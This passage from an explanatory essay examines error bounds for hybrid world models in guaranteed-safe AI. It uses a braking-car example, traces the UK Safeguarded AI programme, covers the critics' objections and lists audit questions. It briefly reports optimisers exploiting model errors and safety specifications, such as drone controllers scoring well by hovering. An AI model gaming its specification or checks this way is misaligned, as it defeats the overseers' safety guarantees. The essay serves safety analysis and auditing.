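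Underestimating braking only makes the car slower. If the network predicts 5.5 ± 0.5 m/s² where the brakes deliver 7, the controller drives at 20 m/s, a speed from which the car could stop in 28.6 m. A route planner that looks for the fastest road will therefore tend to choose roads where the network overestimates braking, so overestimates that are rare across all roads become common on the roads the car uses.

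The effect grows with the number of plans. In the table, each plan independently has a 1% chance of an error outside the envelope, and any such error makes the plan look better than all the correctly predicted ones.

| Plans the controller compares | Chance that the chosen plan is outside the envelope |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% |

This is a worst case, because many errors make a plan look worse or change nothing. But it shows that a 99% bound for plans in general can be almost useless for the plan a controller selects.

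*Towards Safe World Models* lists this preference for over-optimistic predictions as one way model errors lead to unsafe decisions. Removing the model from the finished car may not solve the problem, because a controller that learned from simulated experience can keep the model's biases even if it no longer uses the model to plan.

In tests by Fiedler and colleagues, the search algorithm SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when the assumed function norm was too low. The tests confirm that a search can reach the places where an envelope is wrong, but they don't separate the effect of searching from the effect of the wrong norm.

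Optimisation can also exploit the safety requirement, as it did when drone controllers in Ma and colleagues' comparison scored well just by hovering. Dalrymple and colleagues connect such problems with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They conclude that a safety specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI system that must satisfy it plans well. The same reasoning applies to an error envelope.

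### Remedies

The controller in the example planned for the worst case inside the envelope when it counted on 6.5 m/s² instead of 7, but that doesn't help if the envelope is wrong.

A bound that holds for every state solves the problem because it also holds for whichever states the controller chooses. Proved bounds hold for every state with respect to their reference equation. Smoothness-based bounds do so if the assumed constant is correct. If the constant is too low in one small region, a controller may steer toward that region.

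Engineers can adjust a statistical bound for the number of plans the controller chooses among. If it chooses among 1,000 plans and the total failure probability must stay below 1%, each plan's envelope may fail with probability at most 0.001%. Split conformal prediction then needs at least 99,999 held-out cases for each plan's envelope. The adjustment also requires a fixed list of plans, whereas most controllers can choose from a continuous range of speeds and steering angles.

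It is often easier to limit what the controller can gain from an error. A fixed speed limit of 20 m/s would have prevented the 47.3 m stop, whatever the network predicted. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that the pressure to optimise ends. For example, a car that has to arrive within 30 minutes, rather than as early as possible, can stop searching once it finds a route that is fast enough.

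Engineers can also search for the errors before the controller acts on them. They could test the brakes first on the roads the route planner ranks as fastest, which would probably reveal a harmful overestimate much sooner than testing on random roads. But these stops aren't a random sample, so engineers still need fresh test cases with the final controller to calculate a failure rate.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general reason for optimism. They argue that an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous must be operating in a world that a model can predict accurately. This may be true, but it does not give engineers such a model. The AI system's own predictions could be accurate but impossible to audit, leaving people with no independent way to check its error bounds.

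### How the Safeguarded AI programme has changed

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme has dealt with the relocation problem partly by choosing suitable applications. In 2024, Dalrymple made audited models the root of trust and set criteria for early demonstrations. Scientists must broadly agree on how the system works, they must be able to measure it in enough detail, and small differences in its starting conditions must not dominate its behaviour. The difficulty should be that the system has many parts or takes too long to compute. His examples include electricity grids and supply chains.

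These criteria favour surrogates, which speed up a known calculation, over residuals. If a network corrects for an effect nobody understands, the application may not meet the criteria.

In May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a new version of Dalrymple's thesis. The programme has cancelled its machine-learning part and moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann gives two reasons, neither of which concerns error bounds. The first is that AI progressed faster than expected. The second is that she considers timely international agreement on the original approach less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

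The new thesis calls for a common modelling language that can express both conventional and neural components. A formal language can express any neural network, so the practical task is to store and analyse large networks efficiently. For a hybrid model, a common language would let one program handle f and g together, but it wouldn't provide ε.

Ammann agrees with much of what the critics say about where trust ends up. As AI systems produce more of the proofs, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She sees this as a reason to build better tools to help human auditors find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She also wants monitors that compare observations with the model during operation. The thesis lists as an open problem how someone who did not produce a proof can know that it refers to the system in front of them. This is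 Dickson's objection about the machine and its proof.

The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where the reference is usually a program. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, a small verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. For models of climate, ecosystems or the economy, she suggests that verification may have to target consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check can usefully find contradictions between parts of a large model. But as Oreskes and colleagues observed of similar checks, consistency does not show how reliably a model represents nature, so it cannot replace an error envelope.

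### What critics still dispute

Dickson reads supporters of formal verification as promising a failure rate of zero, and would find their claims much more reasonable if they promised only rough estimates of failure rates. Martinez Suñe replied under Dickson's post that the approach doesn't depend on a zero failure rate, because a safety specification can itself limit the probability of harm. This narrows the disagreement for a hybrid model with a statistical bound, since both sides can accept that the result is a probability that depends on stated conditions. They still disagree about whether anyone can meet those conditions in the cases that matter most.

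The critics' best examples come from biology. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, while a model of a new virus might have to cover years in a human body. Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In such cases, there is no formal core for a network to correct.

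A commenter under Dickson's post fairly objected that the actual proposals address narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can produce certain known pathogens. Proving that a synthesiser can't make any sequence on a fixed list requires no model of the human body. But that narrower proof leaves more of the danger outside the specification, because it gives no protection against harmful sequences that aren't on the list.

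A hybrid model's guarantee depends on the envelope, so run-time monitoring is useful because it can detect some of the cases in which the envelope fails. In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. That would be right if the guarantee were unconditional.

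### What regulators can reasonably demand

Authorities have sometimes demanded more than modellers can provide. Oreskes and colleagues quote a US Department of Energy definition of validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", and argue that nobody can establish this, even in theory. But a regulator can't simply accept a model. In a 1986 case about emission limits for power plants, a US federal appeals court found the government liable because it had made no effort to determine how reliable its model was.

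Oreskes and colleagues hold modellers responsible for demonstrating how closely a model matches the world and stating the limits of that match. An error envelope with an operating domain does this in a form that others can test. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar practice in other safety-critical industries, where developers must list every assumption behind the claim that their system meets the required level of risk. Regulators and the public can then challenge any assumption they find unacceptable.

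The table lists six questions that an auditor could ask about an envelope, with possible answers for the braking car.

| Question | A good answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What is the reference? | The measured braking of production cars | A simulator that the developer treats as if it were the car |
| What is the operating domain? | Level roads, discs below 500 °C and no trailer, with sensors that can detect each limit | "Normal driving conditions" |
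| What kind of bound is it? | A statistical bound that covers a whole stop with a probability of 99% | An average error, or a probability for a single time step |
| What does it assume? | Future stops have the same mix of temperatures, tyre wear and road surfaces as the test stops | A smoothness constant that comes only from the steepest slope in the data |
| Are the test data independent? | A separate team recorded the stops with the final controller and used them once | The developers retrained the network after a failed test and reused the same stops |
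| What happens if the bound is wrong? | A list of impact speeds for different errors, and a fallback that doesn't rely on the bound | A statement that the bound will not fail |

An auditor should also ask for tests just outside the operating domain, because failed tests help to show where a model stops working. If braking becomes much weaker at 510 °C, a 20 °C error in the temperature estimate matters far more than if braking weakens gradually up to 600 °C. Oreskes and colleagues report that some analysts of nuclear waste sites considered tests outside the operating domain a waste of resources, because they had no bearing on compliance.

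Test data are no longer independent once developers use the results to adjust or choose a model. Oreskes and colleagues describe how hydrologists would fit a model to one half of their data and then "verify" it on the other half. The comparison was usually unfavourable, so they adjusted the model again, and the second half became part of the fitting. Developers who try braking networks until one passes can likewise optimise against the test, much as a controller optimises against the model. Suppose each network leaves its envelope in 1% of stops. A single network has only a 5% chance of passing 299 test stops without a failure, but if developers try 20 such networks and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

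The last question matters because some violations are much worse than others. If the brakes deliver 4.9 m/s² instead of the guaranteed 5.3, the car hits an obstacle 40 m away at about 10 km/h. At 4.5 m/s² it hits the obstacle at 23 km/h, and at 3 m/s² at 46 km/h. An auditor might accept some doubt about whether the first case could happen if the engineers have strong, separate evidence that the third won't happen.
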